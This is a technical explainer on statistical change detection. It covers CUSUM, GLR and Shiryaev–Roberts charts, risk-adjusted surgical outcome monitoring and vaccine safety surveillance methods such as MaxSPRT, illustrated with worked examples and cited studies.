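The chart compares two explanations of each weekly count *y*, a mean of 10 and a mean of 20. Under the Poisson distribution, the probability of *y* outcomes is e^(−*μ*) × *μ*^*y* / *y*!, where *μ* is the mean. Dividing the probability for a mean of 20 by the one for a mean of 10 gives the likelihood ratio, 2^*y* × e^(−10). Its logarithm is the week's evidence for the higher rate:

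evidence = *y* ln 2 − 10.

If the weeks are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply, so their logarithms add. A weekly count of 15 or more is evidence for a doubling, and a lower count is evidence against it. The mean log-likelihood ratio per week is 10 ln 2 − 10 = −3.07 before the change and 20 ln 2 − 10 = +3.86 after it. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) explains that this mean is negative before the change and positive after it for any two different distributions.

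A plain sum would sink further below zero with every normal week. After a normal year it would average about −160, and severity would then have to stay doubled for about 41 weeks just to bring it back to zero. Page's chart therefore resets the sum to zero whenever it would become negative:

*W*(*t*) = max{0, *W*(*t*−1) + *y*(*t*) ln 2 − 10}.

The chart starts at zero and raises an alarm when *W*(*t*) reaches the threshold *h*. The table shows a chart with *h* = 4 over six hypothetical weeks.

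| Week | Serious outcomes | Evidence | *W* |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 9 | −3.76 | 0 |
| −3 | 12 | −1.68 | 0 |
| −2 | 16 | +1.09 | 1.09 |
| −1 | 11 | −2.38 | 0 |
| 0 | 18 | +2.48 | 2.48 |
| 1 | 17 | +1.78 | 4.26 (alarm) |

Neither of the last two counts would have reached a single-week threshold of 19.

Because of the reset, a positive *W* equals the largest sum of evidence from any possible starting week to the present, so the monitor does not need to know when severity rose. In week 1, the sum is 1.78 if the rise began that week, 4.26 if it began in week 0 and 1.88 if it began in week −1, and *W* is 4.26. The largest sum starts in the week after *W* was last zero, which is the chart's estimate of when the rise began.

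When the number of cases varies, the chart uses the expected count *s*₀*N*(*t*), the normal severity rate times the number of cases. The evidence for a rise by a factor *r* is then

*y*(*t*) ln *r* − (*r* − 1) *s*₀*N*(*t*).

When cases double to 2,000 a week, the evidence becomes *y* ln 2 − 20, so an average count of 20 lowers the sum instead of raising it. *Adaptive Resources Allocation CUSUM for Binomial Count Data Monitoring* (Hu, Mei and colleagues, 2022) uses a similar chart for positive COVID-19 tests in Washington State counties, where the number of tests varies by county and day.

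Unkel and colleagues give a version for large counts, which they advise against using for rare events. Each week it adds (*y* − *μ*)/*σ* − *k*, where *σ* is the standard deviation and *k* is often 1/2. For normally distributed data, *k* = 1/2 is best for detecting a rise of one standard deviation, which in the example is a rise from 10 to about 13.

### False alarms and detection time

A standard way to find the average run length of a CUSUM chart is to divide the range from zero to *h* into many small steps, calculate the chance of moving from each step to every other step in one week, and solve the resulting equations. In the example, *h* = 4 gives an average run length of about 390 weeks.

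The next table compares this chart with an alarm at 20 or more outcomes in a single week. An alarm in week 0 counts as a detection time of zero, and *W* is assumed to be zero when severity rises.

| | Average run length | Average detection time if severity doubles | Average detection time if severity rises by half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm at 20 in a single week | 290 weeks | 0.9 weeks | About 7 weeks |
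| CUSUM with *h* = 4 | 390 weeks | 0.8 weeks | About 5 weeks |

The CUSUM has fewer false alarms and detects both rises sooner. The gain is small for a doubling, which a single count often reveals, and larger for a 50% rise. For rises below about 44%, the chart's evidence is still negative on average. It will eventually raise an alarm, but only when chance produces a run of high counts.

### The sense in which the chart is optimal

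No rule can be the fastest for every starting week and every history, so proving that a rule is optimal requires a definition of delay. Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution*, proposed rules that are optimal in the limit of rare false alarms. His criterion is the average delay after the change, given the least favourable starting time and the least favourable data before the change. The best rule has the smallest worst-case average among all rules with at least a given average run length.

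A CUSUM chart's detection delay is worst when the sum is at zero just before severity rises. *Window-Limited CUSUM for Sequential Change Detection* (2022) explains that this worst-case delay is the same no matter when the rise begins. The monitor can therefore calculate it from a chart that starts at zero with severity already raised.

Lorden showed that Page's chart approaches the shortest possible worst-case delay as the average run length grows. In 1986 G. V. Moustakides proved that the chart is exactly optimal by this criterion for any average run length. *Asymptotically Optimal Change Detection for Unnormalized Pre- and Post-Change Distributions* (2024) adds the condition that the threshold must produce exactly the required run length, which is not always possible with whole-number counts. In the example, the average run length jumps from about 125 weeks to about 200 as *h* passes 3.17,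 because a single count of 19 is then no longer enough to raise an alarm.

Xie and colleagues call Lorden's criterion pessimistic because it assumes the least favourable data before the change. The statistician Moshe Pollak proposed an alternative that averages over all histories that have not yet produced an alarm and assumes the worst case only for the time at which the change starts. The CUSUM chart is also optimal by this criterion in the limit of rare false alarms.

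The exact result requires independent observations that follow one known distribution before the change and another afterwards. In practice, a monitor has to estimate the baseline, and small errors matter. If the true baseline in the example is 11 outcomes a week instead of 10, the average run length of the CUSUM falls from 390 weeks to about 115. The average run length of the single-week threshold falls less, from 290 weeks to 108. For the same reason, Unkel and colleagues warn that a CUSUM can react to small changes in reporting efficiency unless the monitor frequently resets the baseline.

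Mei (2006), in *Sequential change-point detection when unknown parameters are present in the pre-change distribution*, addresses cases where the baseline is uncertain. He fixes the acceptable detection delay at a given raised level and tries to make false alarms as rare as possible, rather than fixing the false-alarm rate at one assumed baseline.

### A rule of thumb for detection time

Lorden's theory also provides a first estimate of how quickly an alarm can come:

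detection time ≈ ln(average run length) / (mean evidence per period after the change).

The denominator is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which measures how easy it is to tell the raised distribution from the normal one. If the mean of Poisson counts rises from *μ*₀ to *μ*₁, the divergence is *μ*₁ ln(*μ*₁/*μ*₀) − (*μ*₁ − *μ*₀). The table applies the rule to the example with an average run length of 390 weeks, assuming a chart designed for each rise.

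| Rise in severity | Mean evidence per week | Estimated detection time |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling (10 to 20 outcomes) | 3.86 | 1.5 weeks |
| By half (10 to 15) | 1.08 | 5.5 weeks |
| By a fifth (10 to 12) | 0.19 | 32 weeks |

The estimate depends on the logarithm of the run length, so making false alarms ten times rarer adds only 2.3/3.86 = 0.6 weeks to the estimate for a doubling. The number of outcomes has a much larger effect. If the system normally produced one serious outcome a week instead of ten, each week would provide a tenth of the evidence and the estimate for a doubling would rise to 15 weeks.

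The same theory suggests setting *h* to the logarithm of the desired average run length, which is safe but can be far too cautious. The logarithm of 390 is about 6, whereas a threshold of 4 is enough in the example. With *h* = 6, the average run length would be several times longer than intended, and detection would be slower.

Part of the discrepancy comes from *overshoot*. The theory treats the sum as if it stopped exactly at the threshold, but a single count of 22 adds 5.2, enough to take the sum from zero to well past 4. *Beyond boundaries* (Bartroff and Tartakovsky, 2024), a review of Lorden's work, describes a related test that decides whether a probability is 0.4 or 0.6. Correcting for overshoot in that test lowers the likelihood ratio needed for a decision by a factor of about 15.

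*First-order optimal sequential subspace change-point detection* (2018) treats a constant in the relation between threshold and run length as unimportant for the asymptotic analysis. In the example, the actual run length is about seven times the e⁴ ≈ 55 that the simple rule implies. The detection-time estimate is closer, at 1.5 weekly counts after a doubling compared with an actual average of 1.8. But when detection takes only a week or two, whether week 0 counts as zero or one matters as much as the rest of the calculation.

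### Adjusting for the risk of each patient

An ordinary CUSUM will raise an alarm if a surgeon begins to receive sicker patients, who are more likely to die, even if the surgery is as good as before. Steiner, Cook and colleagues (2000), in *Monitoring surgical performance using risk-adjusted cumulative sum charts*, solve this by estimating each patient's risk of death before the operation.

They define a rise through the *odds* of death, the chance of dying divided by the chance of surviving, because doubling a high probability could take it above 100%. For a patient with expected risk *p*, a chart designed to detect a doubling of the odds adds

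- ln[2/(1 + *p*)] if the patient dies
- −ln(1 + *p*) if the patient survives.

As before, the chart updates after each patient, resets at zero and alarms at a threshold. When a patient's expected risk of death is 2.5%, a death adds 0.67 and a survival subtracts about 0.02. When the expected risk is a little over 50%, a death adds only 0.26 and a survival subtracts 0.43.

Suppose a hospital's patients normally have a 2% risk of death. It then receives 100 patients with a 10% risk, of whom 10 die, as expected. An unadjusted chart uses the 2% risk for everyone. Each death adds 0.673 and each survival subtracts 0.020, so the 100 patients add about 4.9, enough to trigger an alarm set at 4.5. With the correct risk of 10%, each death adds 0.598 and each survival subtracts 0.095, for a total of −2.6. If the odds of death had doubled, about 18 of these patients would have died and the adjusted total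 would be +2.9.

Steiner, Cook and colleagues tested the chart on 6,994 heart operations at one British centre between 1992 and 1998. Patients died within 30 days of 461 of these operations. The researchers used the first two years of data to estimate how the risk of death depended on the Parsonnet score, which combines age, diabetes, kidney function and other factors. The estimated risks ranged from 2.5% to 86%. They then ran the chart as if monitoring had begun in 1994.

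For one experienced surgeon, the unadjusted chart raised an alarm shortly before the end of 1994. The alarm disappeared after adjustment, because the surgeon had treated unusually sick patients. The trainees had a death rate of only 2.5%, and an unadjusted chart designed to detect improvements signalled in March 1995. They had been given the easier operations, and after adjustment their results were about as good as expected.

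A threshold of 4.5 gave an average run length of about 9,600 patients, or nine years at this centre. If the odds of death doubled, the chart took 215 patients on average to raise an alarm. A chart with the same average run length that added up observed minus expected deaths took 485. Steiner and Woodall (2016), in *Debate*, later reached a similar conclusion in simulations that compared the risk-adjusted CUSUM with the variable life-adjusted display, a widely used plot for monitoring surgical results case by case.

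The logarithmic rule can set the threshold much too high when each observation provides little evidence. Here it gives a threshold of 9.2, the natural logarithm of 9,600, which is twice what the chart needed.

The accuracy of the adjustment depends on the risk model. The Parsonnet score leaves out lung disease and how difficult the coronary arteries are to operate on. Steiner, Cook and colleagues defend these omissions because surgeons could exaggerate such subjective factors, knowingly or not, and so always appear to do better than predicted. They recommend that after an alarm an independent clinician examine the deaths for risks the model missed. The alarm may also have a cause outside the operating theatre, such as poor care afterwards.

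An unlucky estimate of the risks could still have brought back the false alarm. When Steiner, Cook and colleagues re-estimated the model from 1,000 random resamples of the early data, the 95th percentile of the experienced surgeon's chart briefly crossed the threshold in 1995.

### When the size of the rise is unknown

A CUSUM for a doubling responds slowly to smaller rises, and the monitor rarely knows the size in advance. The *generalised likelihood ratio* (GLR) chart tries every possible starting week and, for each one, the rise that best fits the data since then. If *Y* outcomes have occurred over *n* weeks, against a baseline of 10 a week, the best-fitting mean is *Y*/*n*. When this is above 10, the evidence for a rise is

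*Y* ln[*Y*/(10*n*)] − (*Y* − 10*n*).

The GLR chart uses the largest value over all starting weeks. In the six weeks of the earlier table, starting from week 0 gives 35 outcomes against 20 expected and a value of 4.6. Starting from week −2 gives 62 outcomes against 40 expected and a value of 5.2. It would therefore estimate a smaller rise, to 15.5 outcomes a week, that began two weeks before the true change.

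This flexibility requires a higher threshold, because random variation has more chances to resemble some kind of rise. It also makes the calculation longer, since in general no simple formula updates the GLR from one week to the next. Xie and colleagues describe reducing the work by considering only starting weeks within a recent window or by choosing from a short list of possible sizes for the rise. With such a list, the monitor can run an ordinary CUSUM for each size and raise an alarm when any CUSUM crosses a common threshold.

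A *mixture* chart averages the likelihood ratio over possible sizes of rise instead of using only the best-fitting size. The monitor chooses how much weight to give each size, so the weights can reflect prior knowledge, for example that a tenfold increase is much less plausible than a doubling.

### Bayesian alternatives

The charts so far make no assumption about when severity is likely to rise. The method of the mathematician Albert Shiryaev starts from a probability *ρ* that the rise begins in any given week, if it has not happened yet. Each week, the monitor updates the probability *p* that severity has already risen. Before seeing the new count, it increases to

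*q* = *p* + (1 − *p*)*ρ*.

If the new count has likelihood ratio *L*, Bayes' rule then gives

new *p* = *qL* / (*qL* + 1 − *q*).

Suppose that *ρ* is 1% and that *p* is close to zero before week 0. A count of 18 has a likelihood ratio of 11.9, which raises *p* to about 11%. The count of 17 in week 1 has a likelihood ratio of 5.95, which raises *p* to 44%. A monitor who required a probability of 90% would wait for more evidence.

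This output is easier to interpret than a CUSUM value, but it depends on *ρ*. When *ρ* is correct and the other assumptions hold, Shiryaev's rule has the shortest average delay for a given probability that the alarm comes before the rise. But monitors rarely know how often a new danger will appear, and one who sets *ρ* too high will raise alarms on weak evidence.

The *Shiryaev–Roberts* chart avoids choosing *ρ* by letting it approach zero. Its statistic starts at *R* = 0 and follows

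*R*(*t*) = [1 + *R*(*t*−1)] × *L*(*t*).

This chart adds up the likelihood ratios for every possible starting week, whereas a CUSUM uses only the most plausible one. In the six example weeks, *R* reaches 107 in week 1. The simplest threshold is the desired average run length, so a monitor who wanted an average of 390 weeks between false alarms would not yet act. Overshoot makes this threshold too cautious as well.

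Pollak's *Optimal Detection of a Change in Distribution* derived an almost optimal rule as a limit of Bayesian rules. *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) reports that charts based on the Shiryaev–Roberts statistic have strong optimality properties when false alarms are rare. Xie and colleagues give the same first-order detection time for the Shiryaev–Roberts and CUSUM charts, so the choice between them matters less than a good baseline.

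### When a single-week threshold is better

The CUSUM is optimal in terms of average delay. If only an immediate alarm is useful, a single-period threshold is the better choice. Xie and colleagues cite a proof that, for a given false-alarm rate, such a threshold maximises the chance of detecting a change in the period when it occurs. In the example, an alarm at 21 or more outcomes has a 44% chance of detecting a doubling in week 0, the same as the CUSUM with *h* = 4 starting from zero, but the threshold's average run length is 630 weeks, compared with 390 for the CUSUM. The CUSUM makes up for this in later weeks because it accumulates evidence from counts that were high but not high enough to trigger an alarm on their own.

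A single-week threshold also suits a rise that lasts only a week, because adding up later counts helps little. It is easier to explain to the people who have to respond, and a false burst of reports in one week does not affect the next week's value.

The comparison is less clear for shorter baselines. Dunfee and Hegler (2007), in *Biological Terrorism Preparedness*, simulated outbreaks that rose and fell linearly over 3 to 15 days. They compared the CDC's C1 method and two related methods with a CUSUM of the differences between observed and predicted counts. When the prediction used eight weeks of data, the CUSUM missed far fewer outbreaks, but C1 was slightly faster on the outbreaks it detected.

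Dunfee and Hegler recommend replacing the CDC's methods with a CUSUM, but much of the gain seems to have come from the length of the baseline. A CUSUM whose predictions used only seven days of data performed much like C1, though it raised alarms slightly faster and missed many more outbreaks. A baseline that short soon includes the outbreak itself, and accumulating evidence cannot make up for that.

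## Cumulative charts when outcomes arrive late

In the worked example, a CUSUM chart tuned to a doubling adds *y* ln 2 − 10 each week, where *y* is the number of reports. If every outcome became known in the week of the case, the chart would gain 3.86 a week on average once severity had doubled. With the usual delays, the formula is the same, but expected weekly reports rise gradually, to 12, 15, 18 and then 20.

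| | Week 0 | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reports | 12 | 15 | 18 | 20 |
| Average weekly evidence | −1.7 | +0.4 | +2.5 | +3.9 |

In week 0, every new case is already twice as dangerous, but the 12 reports fit the normal mean of 10 better than a mean of 20, so the evidence for a rise is negative.

Tuning the chart to a smaller rise does not solve the problem. A chart tuned to a 20% rise would gain 0.19 in week 0, but from week 3 onward it would gain only 1.6 a week instead of 3.9.

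### Sorting reports by the week of the case

The monitor can do better by labelling each report with the week of its case and comparing each cohort with what it should normally have produced by now. For a cohort of age *a* with *y* reports so far, the evidence for a doubling is

*y* ln 2 − 10*F*(*a*),

where *F*(*a*) is again the share of outcomes known by that age. At the end of week 0, the new cohort has 4 reports on average, compared with the normal 2. The average evidence is therefore 4 ln 2 − 2 = 0.77.

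No chart based on the weekly total can match this. If a chart is tuned to a rise in total reports by a factor *r*, its average evidence in week 0 is 12 ln *r* − 10(*r* − 1), which peaks at 0.19 when *r* = 1.2. The label quadruples the evidence because two extra reports stand out more against an expected 2 than against an expected 10. The eight reports from older cohorts contain no information about the new cases and only add random variation.

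The next table gives the average evidence from each week's reports. The second row is for an ideal chart, built with advance knowledge of how the total will rise after a doubling.

| | Week 0 | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports sorted by cohort | 0.77 | 1.93 | 3.09 | 3.86 |
| Weekly totals, expecting the gradual rise | 0.19 | 1.08 | 2.58 | 3.86 |
| Weekly totals, expecting an immediate doubling | −1.68 | 0.40 | 2.48 | 3.86 |

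By week 3 all the reports come from the more dangerous cases, and the label no longer helps.

To run the chart, the monitor adds up the evidence from the oldest cohort to the newest and resets the sum to zero whenever it would become negative. Here is a hypothetical example at the end of week 1.

| Week of the case | Reports so far | Normal number by now | Evidence | Running sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
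| −2 | 9 | 10 | −3.76 | 0 |
| −1 | 7 | 8 | −3.15 | 0 |
| 0 | 9 | 5 | +1.24 | 1.24 |
| 1 | 5 | 2 | +1.47 | 2.70 |

An alarm goes off if the last sum reaches the threshold. The following week, the monitor has to recalculate the rows for incomplete cohorts, because they have gained reports and their normal numbers have risen. Rows for complete cohorts no longer change. Noufaily and colleagues also add up recent cohorts, but they fix the number of cohorts in advance, whereas here the number depends on when the sum last reset.

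### What lateness costs in detection time

The first-order rule for detection time divides the logarithm of the average run length by the evidence per week. It assumes that every week after the change is equally informative, which is not true when reports are late. Liang, Tartakovsky and Veeravalli (2021), in *Quickest Change Detection with Non-Stationary Post-Change Observations*, extend the theory to data that keep changing after the change point, such as infections at the start of an epidemic wave. Let *g*(*n*) be the total average evidence from the first *n* observations after the change. When false alarms are rare, the shortest possible worst-case detection time is approximately the *n* at which

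*g*(*n*) = ln(average run length).

Liang and colleagues prove this for independent observations with a known normal distribution, and construct a CUSUM that approaches this limit. The result no longer holds if the raised distribution drifts back towards normal so quickly that total evidence grows only logarithmically with time.

They did not study reporting delays, but their formula is easy to apply to the worked example. Sorted by cohort, the reports of week *k* provide average evidence of 3.86 × *F*(*k*), so

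*g*(*n*) = 3.86 × [*F*(0) + *F*(1) + … + *F*(*n* − 1)].

The shares *F* are 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and then 1. They fall short of 1 by 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, a total of 1.5, which is exactly the mean reporting delay in weeks. The two figures always agree, because an outcome reported after *d* weeks is missing from the data for *d* weeks. From the third week of data onward, *g*(*n*) is therefore 3.86 × (*n* − 1.5), and

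detection time ≈ ln(average run length)/3.86 + 1.5.

Suppose the monitor accepts an average of one false alarm every 20 years, or 1,040 weeks. The natural logarithm of 1,040 is 6.95, so the estimate is 1.8 weeks without delay and 3.3 weeks with it. The table also shows the same calculation for weekly totals.

| Data and chart | First-order detection time |
|---|---|
| No reporting delay | 1.8 weeks |
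| Late reports, sorted by cohort | 3.3 weeks |
| Late reports, weekly totals, expecting the gradual rise | 3.8 weeks |
| Late reports, weekly totals, expecting an immediate doubling | 4.1 weeks |

Sorting by cohort thus recovers half a week to three-quarters of a week. The remaining 1.5 weeks are the price of lateness itself.

These estimates assume independent Poisson counts, a known severity rate and delay distribution, and a single doubling that affects only new cases. The last row also assumes that the sum is zero at the end of week 0. All four figures count week 0 as the first week. They ignore overshoot and chance variation, so they are more reliable for comparing the charts than for predicting the date of an alarm.

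In this calculation, late reporting delays the alarm by at most the mean reporting delay. With ten times as many cases, the earliest 20% of reports from the newest cohort would provide average evidence of 7.7 in week 0, more than the 6.95 required, so slower reports would not delay the alarm. In a small system with one serious outcome a week, late reporting raises the estimated time to an alarm from 18 weeks to 19.5. Most of that time is due to the rarity of harm, so faster reporting would help very little.

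### Following patients day by day

Hospitals often judge an operation by whether the patient is alive, or the implant still working, after a fixed period such as 30 days or a year. If a chart adds each patient only at the end of a 30-day period, a death on day 2 does not appear until day 30. Adding deaths immediately but survivors only after 30 days would make recent care look worse than it is.

Survival-time charts remove the wait by spreading each patient's expected harm over the follow-up period. They use the *hazard*, the chance that the event happens today to a patient who has not yet had it. P. Biswas and J. D. Kalbfleisch published such a chart in 2008. For a rise in the hazard by a factor *r*, the chart changes over any period by

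(number of events) × ln *r* − (*r* − 1) × (expected number of events),

and it resets at zero like any CUSUM. The expected number is the sum of the daily hazards of all patients under observation. A Cox regression model adjusts each patient's hazard for age and other risk factors.

Suppose a hospital is following 100 patients, each with a 0.1% chance of dying on any given day. A chart designed to detect a doubling of the death rate falls by 0.1 a day while nobody dies and rises by 0.69 at each death, so one death offsets about a week without deaths. A patient who leaves the hospital's care stops contributing from that day, but the days already observed still count.

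Following patients individually does not by itself solve the problem with weekly totals. The Biswas–Kalbfleisch chart tests whether the hazard rose on some date for everyone under observation, including patients treated earlier. If the delays in the worked example were the time harm takes to occur, 12 events would happen in week 0 against 10 expected, and the chart would again fall by 1.7 on average. *The STRAND Chart* describes a similar weakness. Because the chart records events in the order they happen, not the order in which patients were treated, it may miss a cluster of failures among patients treated around the same time. One suggested remedy is to give recent patients more weight.

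The chart suits a danger that affects all current patients at once, such as a contaminated drug used in aftercare. For a faulty new implant, a test that includes only patients treated since the fault appeared works better.

### When neither the start nor the size is known

The *continuous-time generalised rapid response CUSUM* (CGR-CUSUM) of Gomon and colleagues does this. For every possible first affected patient, it counts the events *N* among that patient and all later ones, and compares them with the expected number *Λ*. When *N* is larger than *Λ*, the evidence is

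*N* ln(*N*/*Λ*) − (*N* − *Λ*).

As in the GLR chart, *N*/*Λ* is the estimated rise, and the chart takes the largest value over all possible starting points. Here, each starting point is a possible first affected patient.

The estimate is very unstable when few events are expected. If a patient's implant fails when only 0.001 failures were expected, the estimated rise is a thousandfold and the evidence is 5.9. When Gomon and colleagues applied the method to Dutch hip replacements, they found that failures on the first or second day after surgery almost always set off an alarm. They therefore capped the estimated rise at sixfold, which reduces the evidence in the example above to 1.8.

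The Dutch data covered 97 hospitals from 2014 to 2019. The national implant register used a *funnel plot* to compare hospitals once a year. The plot shows each hospital's one-year failure rate and the range expected for a hospital of its size. Gomon and colleagues compared the funnel plot with three charts updated monthly. The Bernoulli CUSUM records each implant as a success or failure only after a year, while the other two use each failure as it occurs. The figures are medians for hospitals that the funnel plot flagged within three years, leaving out any that a chart missed.

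| Chart | Months earlier than the funnel plot | Months earlier than the Bernoulli CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| Bernoulli CUSUM | 9 | – |
| Biswas–Kalbfleisch, tuned to a doubling | 15 | 7 |
| CGR-CUSUM, capped at sixfold | 17 | 9 |

Most of the gain over the Bernoulli CUSUM comes from not waiting a year for outcomes. Estimating the size of the rise added only about a month to the gain. The two continuous charts also had stricter limits, with a 5% chance of a false alarm over six years instead of about three years.

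The evidence for a real benefit is weaker than the table suggests. Nobody knows which hospitals truly had a problem. Both continuous charts missed two of the hospitals that the funnel plot flagged, while one chart flagged one hospital that the funnel plot did not, and the other flagged two. The baseline for the first three years used all the data from those years, which someone monitoring in the first months would not have had.

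In simulations, where the true hazard is known, Gomon and colleagues set each chart to an average run length of about 15 years and then raised the hazard from the start. The table gives the average number of days to an alarm.

| True hazard relative to normal | Biswas–Kalbfleisch, tuned to 1.4 | Biswas–Kalbfleisch, tuned to 1.8 | CGR-CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 409 | 639 | 480 |
| 1.4 | 205 | 240 | 229 |
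| 1.8 | 127 | 119 | 117 |
| 2.0 | 110 | 101 | 95 |
| 3.0 | 75 | 65 | 52 |

The detection times in the CGR-CUSUM column come from a simpler chart that is never faster than the CGR-CUSUM, so the true times may be shorter. A wrong guess about the size of the rise delays detection most when the rise is small. The times themselves do not apply to rare harm, because about half of the simulated patients had a failure within a year.

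A second set of simulations used realistic hip replacement data with a doubled hazard. Without a cap, the CGR-CUSUM did worse than the Bernoulli CUSUM in small hospitals, because large chance jumps had raised its threshold. With the cap, it did best in hospitals of every size, even compared with a Biswas–Kalbfleisch chart correctly set to detect a doubling. Gomon and colleagues still suggest the Biswas–Kalbfleisch chart for small hospitals when whoever is monitoring has some idea of the likely size of the rise.

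All these charts rely on the monitor learning of an event on the day it happens. If a death takes two weeks to reach the register, the patient appears to survive for those two weeks and the chart falls too far. The monitor can correct this by using the hazard of a *reported* death, which combines the time to death with the time to report. Gomon and colleagues note that combining data from many hospitals is unlikely to happen in real time.

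### Sequential tests in vaccine safety

Vaccine monitors usually know when a possible danger began, because it starts with the first dose. Their standard method, the *maximised sequential probability ratio test* (MaxSPRT), therefore does not search over starting dates. It counts all adverse events *c* since the first dose that occur within a set period after vaccination, called the *risk window*. If *u* is the number expected from historical rates and *c* is larger, the evidence is

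*c* ln(*c*/*u*) − (*c* − *u*).

This is the CGR-CUSUM formula with a fixed starting point. The monitor repeats the test as data arrive and stops at an alarm or at a planned maximum number of events. The threshold limits the chance of any false alarm during the surveillance period, often to 5%, instead of fixing an average run length.

*Real-time vaccine safety surveillance for the early detection of adverse events* describes an early application to a new meningococcal vaccine for adolescents, using weekly data from eight US health plans. In a doctoral thesis, Leite (2018) identified 31 near real-time systems, mainly in the United States. This Poisson version was the most common test (44%), followed by a binomial version (24%).

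The test's fixed starting point makes it slower to detect a danger that appears later, for example from a faulty batch. Suppose the worked example ran for a year with no reporting delay or excess harm, with 520 events expected and 520 observed, and the event rate then doubled. After three more weeks, the test would compare 580 observed events with 550 expected, and the evidence would be 0.8. A GLR chart could start from the week of the change and compare 60 events with 30 expected, which would give evidence of 11.6.

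Very early events cause the same instability as in the CGR-CUSUM. One event when only 0.01 were expected gives evidence of 3.6. Kulldorff and Silva's *Sequential Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal* requires a minimum number of events before any alarm. For the same overall false-alarm chance, this can make the test more likely to detect a danger and faster on average. Early false alarms no longer use up part of the permitted false-alarm chance, so the threshold can be lower later.

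The binomial version compares the risk window with a control window for the same people, or vaccinated people with a comparison group, so it does not need historical rates. If the control window is twice as long as the risk window and the vaccine is harmless, each event has a one-in-three chance of falling in the risk window.

When an outcome is rare, both versions reliably detect only large rises in risk, even with good data. *Implementing near real time vaccine safety surveillance* (2017) tested them on general-practice records in England. For Guillain–Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disorder, after influenza vaccination, the chance of detection exceeded 80% only if the vaccine raised the risk at least fourfold. For seizures after the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine, the risk had to rise at least 2.5-fold.

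### Correcting the expected count for incomplete data

Influenza vaccination takes place within a few months, so a monitor who waits for complete data may find a danger only after most people have had the vaccine. *Developing Methods for Timely and Frequent Data Accrual in Vaccine Safety Surveillance* (Yih, 2013) describes this problem in Mini-Sentinel, a US system for monitoring medical products, where the most recent data were typically six to nine months old. Switching to sources that data partners updated monthly would cut this delay by about five to eight months.

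Recent data are incomplete because some risk windows are still open and some events have not yet reached the database. Yih gives an example in which 10 events are expected in the six weeks after vaccination.

1. Only two of the six weeks have passed, so the expected number is 10 × 1/3 = 3.3.
2. A quarter of events should involve a hospital stay, and 5% of those records have arrived. The other three-quarters should involve an emergency department, and 60% of those records have arrived. The share available is 0.25 × 0.05 + 0.75 × 0.60 = 46%.
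3. The number of events that should be visible now is 3.3 × 0.46 = 1.5.

Four observed events are more than twice the corrected expected count, though they would look reassuring against the uncorrected count of 10. This is the cohort comparison from the worked example, with *F* split into the risk period and the record delay. The first step assumes that the risk is spread evenly over the six weeks. If most reactions occur within days of vaccination, the corrected expectation is too low and the test will raise too many false alarms.

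*Near real-time vaccine safety surveillance with partially accrued data* (Greene, Kulldorff and colleagues, 2011) describes such corrections in the Vaccine Safety Datalink, the CDC's monitoring project with several health plans, during the 2009/2010 influenza season. Testing before the risk windows had closed made surveillance faster. Correcting for late records avoided a bias against detecting a danger, and this mattered most early in the surveillance. For the binomial test, Greene and colleagues counted an event only if the corresponding weeks of both the risk window and the comparison window had passed. Otherwise the risk window, which often comes first, would have had more time to collect events.

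### When later data contradict earlier data

Events can also disappear from a database when a doctor revises a diagnosis or an audit rejects it. Yih compared successive versions of the data on seizures in young children after influenza vaccination. At one data partner, all three cases in one version were missing from the version five months later, which contained 57 new cases. Two other partners lost none.

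Events lost to later corrections are a greater threat to the false-alarm rate than late events. Silva and Maro (2026), in *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data*, point out that a late event can enter the next Poisson test without raising the chance of a false alarm. But an event that later proves false may already have triggered one. In their binomial example, all four events fall in the risk window. If the vaccine is harmless, each event has a one-in-three chance of falling there, so the probability of all four doing so is 1.2%, low enough for an alarm. If one event turns out to belong in the control window, the probability of at least three out of four is 11%.

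The simulations used the Poisson test with an intended false-alarm chance of 5%. The table shows the results when the data contained events that later dropped out. The second column is for the usual test, and the third is for a test whose threshold allows for up to three such events.

| False events in the data | False-alarm chance, usual test | False-alarm chance, with an allowance of three |
|---|---|---|
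| 0 | 4.8% | 1.4% |
| 1 | 8.5% | 1.4% |
| 2 | 11.9% | 2.8% |
| 3 | 17.0% | 4.7% |

The allowance works but slows detection. When the risk doubled and there were no false events, the allowance increased the expected time to an alarm by almost half, from 16.1 to 23.4 on the study's scale. In real data on a medical product with a known side effect, an allowance of one event raised the first threshold from 16 events to 17. The data contained 16 events, so the allowance delayed a correct alarm.

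A monitor can choose the allowance by measuring how past data changed between versions. Yih instead recommends freezing the data and results of earlier tests. This keeps the sequence of tests consistent, but Silva and Maro consider it unsatisfactory because the frozen data may be wrong.

Researchers disagree somewhat about how quickly surveillance systems need data. *Continuous Versus Group Sequential Analysis for Post-Market Drug and Vaccine Safety Surveillance* concludes that a system should try to obtain data as frequently as possible. Yih considers fresh data necessary for influenza vaccines but probably not worth the effort for routine monitoring. Fresh data require special files for each product and are somewhat less accurate, even after correction. Whether speed is worth the effort seems to depend on how many people will receive the product before complete data arrive.

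### Changed delays, earlier harm and lost patients

All the methods that compare cohorts or patients with a normal reporting schedule depend on that schedule staying the same. If severity is unchanged but reporting speeds up, so that 40% of reports arrive in the first week and the rest in the second, the two newest cohorts will provide average evidence of 2.7 for a doubling of severity until the monitor updates the schedule. Two weeks of truly doubled severity would provide the same amount.

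The timestamps needed for an update can be unreliable. Leite, Andrews and Thomas (2017), in *Timeliness of recording in the Clinical Practice Research Datalink (CPRD)*, measured delays in a British general-practice database by comparing the date of a diagnosis with the date of its entry. They found that the entry date can change when a practice updates its software or transfers records in bulk.

Historical baselines can also mislead when data collection changes. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* describes an early test of sequential methods in the Vaccine Safety Datalink, in which the older whole-cell whooping cough vaccine appeared to cause fewer seizures than its acellular successor. Earlier trials had found the opposite. Recorded seizure rates had been rising strongly, most likely because data collection had improved. Schuemie, Bu and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for both sequential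 testing and systematic error in safety surveillance*, warn that such systematic errors can make MaxSPRT's true false-alarm rate differ from the intended one. They propose combining the test with empirical calibration, which estimates the error from outcomes that the vaccine is known not to affect.

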